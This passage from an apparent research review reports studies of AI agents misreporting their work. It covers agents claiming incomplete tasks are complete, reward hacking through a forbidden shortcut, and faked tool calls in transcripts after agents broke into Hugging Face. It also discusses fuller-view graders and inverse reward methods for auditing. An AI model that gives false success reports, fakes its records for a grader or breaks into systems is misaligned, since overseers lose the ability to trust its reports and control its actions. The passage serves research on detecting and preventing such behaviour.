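| Incomplete, and said so | 152 | 77% |
| Incomplete, and didn't mention it | 213 | 42% |
| Incomplete, but claimed to be complete | 409 | 58% |

Agents missed the most defects when they admitted that their work was incomplete, partly because they admitted this more often on a set of mathematical proofs whose defects were hard to find. A grader who counted the defects found without checking which files the agent had opened would therefore have given these honest reports the lowest marks on average. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding, so the rates do not apply to all work by agents.

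Software tests would not catch every misleading report. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) reports rates of up to 80% for confident patches that fail their tests, but *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a report can misdescribe the work even when the task succeeds.

Smyth and colleagues suggest partial observation by raters as one explanation, but this evidence does not prove it. Another explanation is that the training jobs were easy enough that models always finished them, so "finish the work" and "say that the work is finished" earned the same reward. The two goals would have been observationally equivalent until the work became harder. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes a similar complaint about research on flattery, where most of the evidence is observational and does not separate the effects of a biased reward from those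 of the algorithm that optimizes it.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. They trained three small models to answer questions, rewarding only the visible result, and made a forbidden shortcut available. Use of the shortcut rose from under 1% to over 99%. But in a role-playing test, the same kind of training cut one model's deception rate from 69% to 31%, so rewarding visible results does not always make models less honest.

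### Letting the grader see more

Li and colleagues also trained a second model to read the whole transcript and point out deception, with a third checking its accusations. Use of the shortcut fell to zero, and the models answered 38% to 47% of questions correctly without it. Updating the checker during training was important. With separate, fixed checkers, use of the shortcut ranged from 25% to 100% because the models found behaviour those checkers missed.

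A grader needs records that the agent cannot alter, because the agent produces the transcript itself. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluator METR into the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some of the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained faked tool calls.

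Another remedy is to collect feedback later, as *RLHS* (2025) does after simulating what happens next. *RLHS* mainly addresses people who mispredict the consequences of an answer. Later feedback would also expose the failed installation once the user tried to run the program, but not an error that never has visible consequences.

Developers can also reward honest admissions of failure. OpenAI blamed o3's false claims on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, so it trained on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues found that the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports on 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. This result doesn't show how much the change helped, because there was no version trained the old way for comparison. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) finds that admissions are unstable under reinforcement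 learning. One attempted fix did not detectably change the average rate of false success claims in a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

### Recovering a language model's training reward

An auditor might instead try to infer what a finished model learned to pursue. Rearranging the formula for the best trained model gives

r_a(x) = τ log [trained(a | x) / original(a | x)] + a constant for each prompt.

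This is close to the Hotz–Miller inversion, with the original model as a known starting point. The auditor needs the original model and can't determine the scale of the reward without knowing τ. The method also assumes that training reached the optimum.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used an earlier method to recover rewards from two small models they had trained to avoid toxic language. The recovered rewards classified text as toxic or harmless with 84% and 89% accuracy. These figures may overstate how much the researchers learned about the models' goals, because the method compared harmless text from each trained model with toxic text from its original version. Eight versions of one recovered reward performed about equally well but differed in how much they penalized toxic text and rewarded harmless text. When the training against toxic language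 had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model fell to 50%, no better than chance.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a 7-billion-parameter model trained in turn on five known rewards. They fitted a reward that could pick out the trained model's answer from among answers by the original model. This reward ranked 84% to 88% of pairs the same way as the true reward. They then used it to train a new copy of the original model. A judge preferred the copy's answers to those of the first trained model 46% to 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were equally good.

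This second test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the copy has the same starting point and the same task, so any reward that differs from the true one by a constant for each prompt would also pass. As with firms and engines, matching behaviour under the old conditions does not guarantee correct predictions under new ones. Beigi and colleagues accept that they may not have found the exact training reward, and aim only to explain the change in behaviour. They also need 100 to 500 examples of a bad behaviour to find the parts of the reward that encourage it, so the method is less useful for faults nobody has anticipated.

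Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimate a range of possible rewards and narrow it with five batches of data. A model trained on the average reward after the first batch avoided toxic words by producing incoherent fragments. Rewards from later batches led to fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. For helpfulness, which is harder to define, the recovered reward ranked only 73% of pairs correctly, and using a much larger model barely helped.

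Bou and colleagues interpret the narrowing range as a reduction in non-identifiability. But their overall measure of uncertainty can shrink while some parts of the reward remain undetermined. Choosing more informative data could help more. *Learning from Failures* (2025), for example, concentrates on pairs that the recovered reward ranks wrongly or with low confidence.

All these experiments used rewards that depend only on the text of an answer, so they do not test cases where a model can hide its actions. For the installation agent, a perfect method would recover the reward used in training, which gives 3.3 to both a working installation and a hidden failure. That reward would not reveal what the rater wanted, but an auditor who knew to compare those two outcomes could still use it to find the problem.
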